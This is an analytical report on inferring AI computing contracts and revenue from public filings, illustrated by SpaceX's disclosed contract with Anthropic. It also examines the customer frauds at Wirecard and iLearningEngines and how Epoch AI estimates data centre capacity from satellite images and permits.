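Anthropic published no accounts before it filed its prospectus in October 2026, but some of the firms it did business with were already reporting to investors. When a listed supplier explains where its revenue comes from, it may have to reveal what a private customer spends. In May 2026, SpaceX published the price of a computing contract with Anthropic in the documents for its own share offering.

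### The SpaceX contract

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired his AI company xAI in February 2026. The acquisition included two very large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus (or Colossus 1) and Colossus II. On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1. Ji put this at more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The announcement gave no price, duration or exit terms, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings.

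SpaceX disclosed those terms two weeks later. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. The payments would total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either company could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. The passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted from this first version of the filing didn't include a minimum period or the number of chips. SpaceX added both on 1 June in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026). Neither company could give notice during the first three months, and the capacity included about 325,000 Nvidia chips across the two data centres.

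Dividing the price by the number of chips gives about $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.30 an hour. That rate doesn't apply to other contracts. According to Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, SpaceX also agreed to rent about 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month, which works out to almost $8,400 per chip. Newer chips or different terms could explain the gap. An analyst who knew only Google's payment and used Anthropic's rate would have estimated about 240,000 chips, more than twice the actual number.

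At $15 billion a year, the SpaceX contract would cost Anthropic about a third of the $47 billion run rate it announced in May. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). At the published rate, SpaceX received less than $2.5 billion of that, so an outsider who counted only this contract would have missed more than half of the spending.

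SpaceX did not report what Anthropic would run on the chips. The main clue was Anthropic's statement that the deal would let it raise usage limits on Claude Code.

### How outsiders followed the contract's growth

SpaceX has not named Anthropic in any filing since its final prospectus of 12 June. In its second-quarter report, it attributed 19.5% of its revenue to "Customer B". In the third quarter, the same customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's $14.575 billion in revenue, or about $1.68 billion a month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that a Bloomberg source identified Customer B as Anthropic on 29 October.

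Outsiders could have identified Customer B a week earlier, when SpaceX published the third-quarter figure. Customer B bought computing from SpaceX's AI unit, which had two very large disclosed computing contracts, with Anthropic and Google. Google's full fee did not start until October, and even three months of it would have come to $2.76 billion, or 19% of SpaceX's revenue. Unless SpaceX had signed another huge customer without announcing it, only Anthropic fitted. Anthropic's amended prospectus supports this inference. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the prospectus put the company's spending on short-term computing in the quarter at $5.0 billion, close to the $5.03 billion Customer B paid SpaceX.

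In the quarterly report, only one other customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, at 16.6%. 杨 (2026), in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*, suggests that this was several government agencies combined. If so, Google paid less than $1.46 billion in the quarter.

Customer B's payments of $1.68 billion a month were a third higher than the price in SpaceX's prospectus, which showed that the contract had grown. They did not show the new terms, which came from the buyer. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on Anthropic's offering documents, that the contract was worth up to $84.5 billion. Anthropic's public filing on 26 October put the maximum at $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month in December. The two companies had amended their agreements several times since May.

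Both totals are maximums. Under the October terms, either company can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March 2027 on the other, so both could end by late May. From December onwards, Anthropic was therefore bound to pay for at most six months. At $3.1 billion a month, that is $18.6 billion, or about 15% of the headline amount.

### The data centre before and after the change of tenant

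In May 2026, Anthropic became the tenant of Colossus 1, meaning that it uses computers in a data centre that another firm owns or operates. The site's estimated capacity did not change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images, company statements and official documents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power, the electricity drawn by its computing equipment alone, at 340 megawatts and its computing capacity at the equivalent of 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Both estimates were the same from February to June 2026.

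Some chillers disappeared from the site, but that was before the deal. Epoch AI took the date of Anthropic's arrival from Anthropic's own announcement. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI acknowledges that images may not make clear who owns the chips or who uses them.

Epoch AI was measuring capacity, not looking for signs of a new tenant, and it had only five high-resolution images of the site. But the outside would probably have looked the same anyway, because the chips, their owner and the cooling system did not change. A tenant's use of Colossus II is even harder to assess from outside, because SpaceX was also training its own model, Grok 5, there. Roughly 100,000 of the 325,000 chips in the June description must have been at that site, but even a perfect estimate of its power would not show how much each company used.

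### What US companies must disclose

US accounting standards require a listed company to report any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue. The company must state the amount and which part of the business earned it, but it need not name the customer. Firms under common control count as one customer, as do all federal agencies.

A separate securities rule, Item 101 of Regulation S-K, used to require companies to name any customer whose loss would seriously harm them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) replaced that requirement in 2020 with a general duty to describe any material dependence on certain customers, although in June 2026 Augment described a naming requirement as still in force. Companies now have more freedom to decide whether investors need a customer's name, which helps explain how SpaceX could name Anthropic in June and write "Customer B" in August.

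The SEC also requires companies to publish their most important contracts in full. It generally exempts contracts made in the ordinary course of business, but not those on which the company substantially depends. On 29 May, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX did not file them. It replied that it could easily find other users for the capacity, and that a right to leave on 90 days' notice was inconsistent with substantial dependence.

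SpaceX's argument about other users is plausible when chips are scarce, but the contract was worth about $15 billion a year to SpaceX, whose total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. If the argument is sound, a short notice period can keep the text of even a very large contract private.

Listed companies must also report unusual contracts within four business days in a current report, a form that covers many other kinds of news too. Ordinary-course contracts are again exempt. SpaceX filed ten current reports between its prospectus and the end of October. Only one announced a contract under this rule, the merger agreement with the software company Cursor, and none named Anthropic.

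### CoreWeave's customers and Oracle's backlog

CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, named its main customer in the prospectus it filed in March 2025. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's $1.92 billion revenue in 2024, up from 35% the year before. The two largest customers together provided 77%, which leaves about 15% for the second. The squares of those two shares alone add up to 0.41. By the sampling formula for customer panels, a panel with 1% of CoreWeave's customers would therefore have a typical error of more than 600%.

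Microsoft's payments were about $1.2 billion, less than half a percent of its own revenue, so it had no comparable reason to report them. Later in March, CoreWeave disclosed that OpenAI, a private company, had agreed to pay it up to $11.9 billion through October 2030.

Oracle revealed a much larger OpenAI contract without naming the customer. Its remaining performance obligations, which are sales under signed contracts that it has not yet earned, rose from $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $455 billion at the end of August. The company attributed the increase to four contracts with three customers. A day after Oracle published the figure, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years. OpenAI confirmed an amount of that size later in September.

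Oracle's total showed investors the scale of the new business years before most of the revenue was due, but they needed a journalist's sources to learn who was buying. The total also gives little indication of whether OpenAI could pay for a contract worth many times its annual revenue. The SpaceX contract would barely show in such a total because, if a customer can leave without a substantial penalty, the accounting rules count only the period in which it is bound to pay.

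### How quickly investors use disclosed links

Before the SEC relaxed its rule on naming major customers, many suppliers identified them in annual reports. Cohen and Frazzini (2008), in *Economic Links and Predictable Returns*, tested whether investors acted on these public disclosures. They collected 11,484 supplier–customer pairs from 1980 to 2004 in which both companies were listed. To ensure each link was public, they waited at least six months after the supplier's financial year ended before using it.

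"Economic Links and Predictable Returns" ranked suppliers each month by their customers' share returns in the previous month. It simulated buying the fifth of suppliers whose customers had done best and selling short the fifth whose customers had done worst. The simulated portfolio earned more than 1.5% a month after adjusting for common risk factors. If investors had immediately priced news about customers into suppliers' shares, last month's customer returns would not have predicted this month's supplier returns.

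"Economic Links and Predictable Returns" opens with the example of Coastcast, which made golf-club heads and sold about half of them to Callaway. In June 2001, Callaway cut its forecasts and its shares fell by about 30% in two days. Coastcast's shares barely moved at first, then fell over the next two months.

Cohen and Frazzini attribute the effect to investors' limited attention. The effect was weaker where more mutual funds owned both the supplier and its customer, which supports this explanation because those funds' managers had reason to follow both companies. The results suggest that investors do not always use a published link promptly, even when the data are free.

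However, the sample ends in 2004, and computers now search filings far faster. Bloomberg reported the Anthropic price on the day SpaceX disclosed it. Slow reactions are more likely when the supplier is small and few analysts follow it. The study also used the customer's share price to tell when news had arrived, and a private customer has no listed share price.

### Contracts too small for the 10% rule

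If a supplier with annual revenue R signs a new contract worth C a year, the customer's share of revenue is C ÷ (R + C), which reaches 10% when C is one-ninth of R. The table applies this to the revenue of five suppliers in calendar 2025, or in the financial year that ended in mid-2025 for Microsoft and Oracle. It also shows the share of each supplier's revenue that would come from a contract the size of Anthropic's with SpaceX, at the June price of $15 billion a year and at the December rate of about $37 billion.

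| Supplier | Annual revenue (billions) | New contract needed to reach 10% (billions a year) | Share at $15 billion a year | Share at $37 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $717 | $80 | 2% | 5% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $403 | $45 | 4% | 8% |
| Microsoft | $282 | $31 | 5% | 12% |
| Oracle | $57 | $6 | 21% | 39% |
| SpaceX | $19 | $2 | 45% | 66% |

At the June price, the contract that became SpaceX's largest source of revenue would have been far below the threshold at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. At the December rate, it would have crossed the threshold at Microsoft but not at the other two. These companies have grown since, so their current thresholds are higher. The rule uses a company's total revenue, including Amazon's shops and Google's advertising. If it applied to Amazon's cloud business alone, which had revenue of about $129 billion in 2025, a contract worth $14 billion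 a year would cross the threshold.

Anthropic's draft prospectus listed commitments of $110 billion to Amazon's cloud business, $111 billion to Google's and $31 billion to Microsoft, according to *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026). To cross the threshold, Anthropic would have to spend the Amazon commitment in less than 17 months, the Google commitment in less than two and a half years, and nearly all of the Microsoft commitment within one year. The Amazon agreement runs for ten years, so its average annual cost is about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue.

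Amazon nevertheless disclosed that agreement, probably because it is also a major investor in Anthropic. It valued the agreement at more than $100 billion over ten years in its quarterly reports, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis by the financial software company AllMind. In April, Amazon also described an arrangement to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion in financing. The arrangement would expire 30 months after an event such as a share offering. Anthropic announced its draft prospectus a month later. In July, Amazon reported that the value of its Anthropic shares had risen by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter. The increase was based on the price investors had paid in Anthropic's latest funding round, so it did not directly measure sales.

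A contract between two private companies does not have to appear in any such filing, and a listed supplier can describe a contract without naming the buyer. In August 2026, Bitdeer, a listed company that runs data centres, reported a $10 billion project in Norway for "an AI Lab". AllMind could not identify the lab from public documents.

Even large contracts can take months to appear in filings. SpaceX published the first price within two weeks only because it was about to sell shares. After that, outsiders had to wait for its quarterly reports, and its July revenue from Customer B first appeared on 22 October. The new monthly price appeared four days later, only because Anthropic was by then also preparing to sell shares.

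## Invented business customers at Wirecard and iLearningEngines

SpaceX and Anthropic each published figures for their computing contract, and the figures closely matched. This check works only if the other party to a sale exists and keeps its own records. The German payment processor Wirecard and the US software seller iLearningEngines both reported large B2B sales through partners that outsiders knew little about. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after two banks denied holding €1.9 billion that it had counted as cash. US prosecutors allege that iLearningEngines invented nearly all its customers.

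### Wirecard's third-party partners

Wirecard processed card payments for online shops. When a shopper pays by card, a firm called an acquirer collects the money from the shopper's bank through the card network and passes it to the shop, minus a fee. Acquirers need licences. In countries where Wirecard had none, it claimed to send shops to partner firms that handled the payments and owed it a share of the fees. It called this third-party acquiring.

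Almost all of this business ran through three partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026), a German news agency report from the trial. Wirecard said its share of the fees went into escrow accounts, which a trustee held as security in case shoppers demanded refunds. It could therefore report the revenue and the cash without any money reaching an account in its own name.

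The partners supplied most of Wirecard's operating profit from 2016 to 2018, according to FinTech Futures' *KPMG’s Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits*. They may have supplied all of it. Prosecutors say the rest of the group made losses and that bank loans kept it going.

### What reporters found

In March 2019, the *Financial Times* described visits to the addresses of Wirecard's partners in the Philippines. A reporter found a family home at one address. One of the three main partners shared its premises in Manila with a bus-hire company. These visits were cheap and needed no inside information, but they proved little, because a small payments firm can rent a desk in one place and run its computers in another.

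In October, the newspaper published stronger evidence from internal documents, which listed the clients for whom the Dubai partner had supposedly processed billions of euros in payments. According to FinTech Futures, some of these clients no longer existed and others denied ever having dealt with the partner. Anyone with the list could have made the same enquiries, but it was available only through a leak.

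Publishing such doubts was risky. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, had banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months in February 2019, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, later reviewed how the German authorities had handled the case.

### KPMG's audit and the missing €1.9 billion

After the October article, Wirecard's supervisory board responded by hiring the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. The audit lasted six months, and KPMG's *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020) is dated 27 April. According to NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits*, KPMG couldn't trace the 2016–2018 transactions because the partners held the data and did not cooperate. KPMG also lacked original documents such as bank records. Ravlic, in *KPMG stymied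 in Wirecard investigation*, adds that Wirecard's own managers tried to delay the work.

Busvine, a Reuters reporter, wrote that KPMG could not conclude whether the revenue existed. Wirecard presented this as a good result, announcing in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that the audit had found no incriminating evidence of forged accounts. Its chief executive, Markus Braun, said KPMG had shown the newspaper's allegations to be untrue. But KPMG could not get the bank records, so the lack of incriminating evidence did not show that the revenue was real.

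Estimates of the unverified amount differ. ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal* puts it at roughly half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its operating profit. Wirecard reported revenue of about €4.5 billion over the three years, so half would be more than €2 billion. Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit* gives €1 billion.

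Wirecard defended itself in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), which lists what KPMG had received: contracts, invoices, statements of account, annual accounts, and letters from the partners and trustees confirming their balances. Wirecard also said that its revenue figures matched the account balances. This showed that the documents agreed with one another, but competent forgeries would also agree, and none of the listed evidence came directly from a bank.

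EY, Wirecard's regular auditor, contacted the two Philippine banks that supposedly held the escrow money, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, while finishing its work on the 2019 accounts. Both replied in June that the documents in their names were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. On 18 June, Wirecard announced that EY could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets. Three days later, the Philippine central bank said that none of the money had entered the country's financial system. Wirecard admitted on 22 June that the balances probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency on 25 June.

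### The Munich trial

Braun and two other former managers have been on trial in Munich since December 2022. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) covers the 298th day of hearings, on 3 December 2026. Prosecutors plan to request sentences on 10 December, and the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, but both dates could slip. Prosecutors allege that the accused inflated the accounts for years with invented sales, causing €3 billion of losses.

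Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the charges. He was central to building the network of sham companies through which Wirecard recorded the sales. The former chief accountant denies taking part. Braun, in custody since July 2020, also denies the charges. He says that the third-party business was real and that a group around Jan Marsalek, a fellow board member who disappeared in 2020, diverted the profits without his knowledge.

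The judges have made clear that they don't believe Braun. In September, presiding judge Markus Födisch said during the trial that extensive investigations had found no sign that the third-party business existed or that anyone had diverted its profits. His remark was not a verdict. A Munich civil court had already declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void in May 2022, at the insolvency administrator's request.

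### iLearningEngines

iLearningEngines sold AI software that other organisations were supposed to use for staff training and for automating office work. It became a listed company on 16 April 2024 by merging with Arrowroot, a shell company that had raised money from investors in order to buy a business. The deal valued the combined company at $1.4 billion.

The company reported revenue of about $421 million for 2023. For the second quarter of 2024 it reported $135.5 million, up from $101.2 million a year earlier, according to TipRanks, a stock-market news site. Hedge Fund Alpha, an investment newsletter, reproduced figures from a Hindenburg Research report that put the company's cash at $800,000 in March 2024, against $22 million of debt. That cash equaled about half a day's revenue at the rate reported for the second quarter. A real company can also run short of cash if it grows fast and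 its customers pay late.

Arrowroot's shareholders had the right to take their money back before the merger, and most did. Its trust account fell from $287.5 million to $5.9 million. Withdrawals on this scale were common in such mergers at the time, so they were only weak evidence that investors doubted the revenue.

#### Hindenburg's evidence

Hindenburg, a firm that investigated companies and bet against their shares, published its report on iLearningEngines on 29 August 2024. It stood to gain if investors believed the report. According to Fortune (2024), Hindenburg accused the company of having "artificial partners and artificial revenue" and doubted that it had focused on AI at all before the boom. The shares fell 30% that morning, from around $3 to $2.22.

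Hindenburg claimed that most of iLearningEngines' revenue did not exist. A law firm's notice to investors, *iLearningEngines, Inc. (AILE) Stock Drop Lawsuit Investigation*, quotes Hindenburg's claim that "nearly all" revenue and expenses appeared to run through one undisclosed party, a technology partner. Hindenburg identified the partner, obtained the accounts it had filed abroad, and argued that its business was much too small to fit the sums iLearningEngines reported.

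The alleged arrangement could have inflated sales with little cash changing hands. If a partner supposedly collects $100 million from customers on a company's behalf and is owed $95 million for its services, it can settle by paying the company the $5 million difference. The company still reports $100 million of revenue.

#### Bankruptcy and court cases

iLearningEngines filed for bankruptcy in December 2024. By then, investors had begun to sue. Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2024), for example, was on behalf of people who had bought shares between 22 April and 28 August. A federal court later dismissed a proposed class action over the company's revenue, and did so "with prejudice", which bars the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again. Miller & Chevalier (2026), the law firm that represented founder and former chief executive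 Harish Chidambaran, announced the result on 27 March 2026.

The court held that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged false statements, intent to deceive, a loss caused by the deception, or their right to sue. It was judging the complaint and did not find that the customers were real.

Three weeks after that announcement, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed a ten-count indictment against Chidambaran and the former chief financial officer, Farhan Naqvi. Prosecutors allege that the two men fabricated "virtually all" of the company's customer relationships and revenue, according to Reuters' *Ex-CEO, ex-CFO of bankrupt AI company charged with fraud* (2026). The charges include securities fraud, wire fraud and running a continuing financial crimes enterprise. The alleged scheme involved sham contracts, many of them supposedly worth tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the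 trade publication CFO Dive. Prosecutors must still prove these allegations in court.

New India Abroad, a news site, reports that the alleged sham deals and circular transactions totaled more than $144 million between 2019 and 2025. In a circular transaction, money leaves a company and comes back labelled as a customer's payment. If that figure includes all the money that moved this way, it would barely cover the revenue iLearningEngines reported for the second quarter of 2024, and most of the invented sales would have been recorded without any money moving.

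In its commentary *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), the law firm Debevoise expects more cases against companies that present themselves as AI businesses, even where the alleged misconduct is ordinary accounting fraud. The alleged method did not depend on AI, which mainly gave investors a reason to expect fast growth.

### What consumer data could have shown

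Wirecard's supposed sales started with consumers buying things by card, but card panels record the shop's name, not the firm that processed the payment. To check the sales with card data, an analyst would have needed a list of the partners' clients and a panel that covered their shoppers. With the leaked list, web-traffic estimates might have shown that some of the shops had closed, but the reporters learned more by contacting the shops.

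Consumer data could have shown almost nothing about iLearningEngines. The customers were organisations, whose staff might have reached the software through their employer's own systems. A lack of card payments, app downloads or web visits would have fitted both a real supplier of business software and an invented one.

The more customers a company claims to have, the stronger the evidence of fraud when none of them appear in a data panel. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a company invented all its sales, then finds none of its customers in a panel that includes 1% of all possible buyers. If the sales are real, the probability of finding no customers is 0.99ⁿ, where n is the company's number of customers.

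| Number of customers claimed | Chance that a real company leaves no trace | Probability of invented sales after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 1.05% |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.6% |

An analyst learns almost nothing from finding none of five customers, but finding none of a thousand is close to proof that they were invented. This calculation assumes that the panel could contain the customers. If the panel holds only consumers and the company sells only to firms, finding no customers leaves the probability unchanged at 1%.

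Inventing shoppers is also harder than inventing business partners, because each card sale leaves a record at the shopper's bank and the card network, neither of which the seller controls. To fake millions of sales, a company would need cards, money to pass through them and enough cash to cover the fees. To fake three partners, it would need only a few contracts, invoices and signed letters, and everyone who writes them can be part of the fraud.

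Companies with real shops sometimes invent sales too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the Chinese coffee chain Luckin fabricated more than $300 million of retail sales through related parties in 2019 and early 2020. Before Luckin admitted anything, investigators had filmed customers in its shops, collected thousands of receipts and concluded that it was overstating its sales. Even a retailer found it easier to invent a few large buyers, but outsiders could still check its reported sales by counting customers in its shops.

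### Checking partners' accounts and bank balances

The records that contradicted Wirecard and iLearningEngines came from counterparties or from people who went looking for them.

| Company | Outside record | Who could obtain it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirecard | Partners' business addresses | Anyone able to visit | March 2019 |
| Wirecard | Replies from the Dubai partner's supposed clients | Anyone with the leaked list | October 2019 |
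| Wirecard | Replies from the two Philippine banks | Its auditor, with Wirecard's permission | June 2020 |
| iLearningEngines | Partner's accounts filed abroad | Anyone who could identify the partner | August 2024 |
| iLearningEngines | Bank records of the alleged circular payments | The banks, and investigators with legal powers | April 2026, as an allegation |

A customer's accounts put an upper limit on what it can have bought. If a company reports $100 million of sales to a customer that spent $20 million in total, at least $80 million of those sales needs another explanation. Total spending below the reported sales can expose a false claim, but a customer that spent more than that may still have bought nothing from the company.

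A mismatch can also have innocent explanations. The two companies' financial years may end in different months, or another company in the partner's group may have made the purchases. A reseller may report only its commission as revenue while the supplier reports the full price, much as Anthropic and OpenAI treat some partner sales differently.

The test also depends on where the partner is registered. India, Singapore and the United Kingdom require many private companies to file accounts that anyone can read or buy. Most private companies in the United States don't publish accounts, and neither do most in Dubai, where Wirecard had one of its three main partners. A company that invents a customer can therefore avoid the test by choosing a country where the customer wouldn't have to publish accounts.

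Auditors use a bank confirmation to check whether the money from the sales exists. With the client's permission, the auditor writes to the bank using independently found contact details, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. If the client or a trustee passes on the letter, either could have forged it. A confirmed balance doesn't prove that the customers are real, because a company can also put borrowed money into a real account. But a company that has invented years of profit must eventually account for the missing cash, and Wirecard reported that it was held in escrow.

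Prosecutors date the Wirecard fraud from 2015, so its false figures survived for more than four years, including almost 15 months after the newspaper described the partners' addresses. iLearningEngines had been listed for only four and a half months when Hindenburg published its report, although prosecutors allege that the fraud there began in 2019. The available records help explain the difference, because Hindenburg could compare a partner's own accounts with the company's claims, while Wirecard's critics had to wait for a leak and then for the banks.

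### Whether auditors are the proper check

Many accountants and investors would say that verifying whether customers exist is a job for auditors, whom companies pay to do it, and not for outside data. Auditors can demand contracts, bank statements and direct confirmations that a data firm can't obtain. Wirecard's collapse supports this view. Reporters raised doubts for more than a year, and EY settled the matter within days of hearing from the two banks.

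But EY had approved Wirecard's accounts every year up to 2018. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that for three of those years EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held the escrow money to confirm the balances and had relied instead on documents from the trustee and Wirecard. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed and other public-interest companies.

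EY also saw a draft of KPMG's findings the day before publication. According to ZDNet, EY warned Wirecard that readers could misinterpret the findings without more context, and pointed out inconsistencies in the account of the third-party business. Seven weeks later, EY refused to confirm the cash. The leaked documents had led to KPMG's audit, and KPMG's failure to get bank records made it hard for EY to accept letters from a trustee again. Outside evidence probably determined when EY used its powers as auditor, though it could not replace those powers.

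An auditor had accepted iLearningEngines' annual accounts before its shares were listed, because the merger documents had to include audited figures. An auditor can ask a partner to confirm what it owes, but a partner that is part of the fraud will confirm whatever the company needs. The partner's filed accounts offered a check that did not depend on that confirmation. US rules also require only a lighter review of quarterly results, so nobody had fully audited the $135.5 million reported for the second quarter of 2024. The company was bankrupt by the time the next annual audit was due in early 2025.

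## AI data centres measured from satellite images, permits and heat

A firm would find it much harder to fake a large AI data centre than to fake customers on paper, because anyone who buys a satellite image can check whether the buildings and cooling equipment exist. Epoch AI, the research group that estimated the capacity of Colossus 1, uses these images to work out how much electricity and computing power a site has. This approach measures a firm's equipment instead of its sales, so it works equally well whether the firm sells to consumers, sells to other firms or has no customers.

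### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch AI's staff start most searches with company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases, then look for the exact location. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the area for a large patch of newly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings there, and saw that they looked like an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they also came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

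From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI's staff identify data centres by three features that occur together. Cooling units, which look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, form rows of plain boxes beside the building. A nearby substation receives power from the grid. In the United States the substation is usually a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, while in China a building often covers it. Warehouses instead have trucks and loading areas along their edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report by an imagery analyst who had contributed to Epoch AI's database.

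Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres wide, which is enough to show when land was cleared and when a roof was finished. Counting cooling fans requires pixels about 30 centimetres wide. A recent commercial image at that resolution costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, far less than the hundreds of thousands a year that investors paid for counts of parked cars.

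Permits provide some information that satellite images don't. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data centre normally needs an air permit, and the documents often list the number of planned generators and the power of each. Owners often install enough backup power to cover a site's peak demand. At the largest AI sites, however, backup capacity is increasingly well below the peak, so an analyst relying on the permit alone could underestimate peak demand. Plans can also change after filing. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025.

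Images can also contradict what a company announces. Khazna, a builder of data centres in the Middle East, reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that builders had not finished the foundations in an image taken on 3 April, and that the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". But it had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and by April it expected to complete only a first phase, in December 2026.

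### From cooling units to megawatts

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then give the site's power:

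IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the maximum power of the whole site divided by the maximum power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI uses a default of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners. The cooling overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE because cooling units also remove heat from lights and power supplies.

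Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, offers an unusually good check on the cooling model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model put their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document states the capacity as a flow of water, 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

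144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The model's estimate of the towers' capacity was therefore only 0.6% too low, but the computers need much less than that capacity. An outsider who had only the permit and the formula, and assumed the towers had no spare capacity, would have estimated the building's IT power at between 175 and 210 megawatts. That is more than twice the 79 megawatts given in the database entry, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Even with the other equipment included, the building would use less than half of the towers' nominal capacity. Some of the towers may be spares, and a tower's real capacity also depends on the conditions in which it runs.

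### From megawatts to chips

To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI divides the site's IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each AI server, and IT overhead covers the computing equipment outside those servers. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips rated at 1,000 watts each, or 1,740 watts with overhead, would hold about 57,000 chips. If each chip could do 2.5 times as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, the site would have about 144,000 H100-equivalents. The comparison uses the theoretical maximum in each chip's data sheet, which for the H100 is 1.979 quadrillion low-precision operations a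 second.

Satellite images do not show which chips a data centre contains. Unless the owner has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from estimates of what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The chip type has a large effect on the estimate of computing capacity. In Epoch AI's entry for Omaha, the three working buildings each have 79 megawatts of IT power. The first, which opened in April 2024, adds 40,000 H100-equivalents, while the third, which probably opened at the end of June 2026 with newer chips, adds 111,000.

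In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about a site's power consumption or the number and type of its chips. Cooling models now give a usable estimate of a site's power capacity, which partly answers the first objection, but images still reveal little about the chips. Epoch AI's chip counts combine a power estimate from images with sales estimates from elsewhere, so errors in either affect the total.

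An estimate of power also gives a rough cost. Epoch AI assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities. The three Omaha buildings cost about $9 billion under that assumption. Actual costs depend on the price the owner negotiated for its chips, which outsiders rarely know.

### How accurate the estimates are

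Epoch AI has learned the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. In other cases, it compared the model's predictions with other reference values, such as power estimates based on a known number of chips, and the predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI reduced the largest errors by tuning the model on the same reference data.

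A broader analysis by the same group suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with a true capacity of 100 megawatts, four estimates in five would lie between 71 and 140 megawatts. An error that large would make for a poor estimate of a retailer's quarterly sales, but it matters less for AI data centres because they grow much faster than shops. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a factor of 1.4 corresponds to about five months of growth.

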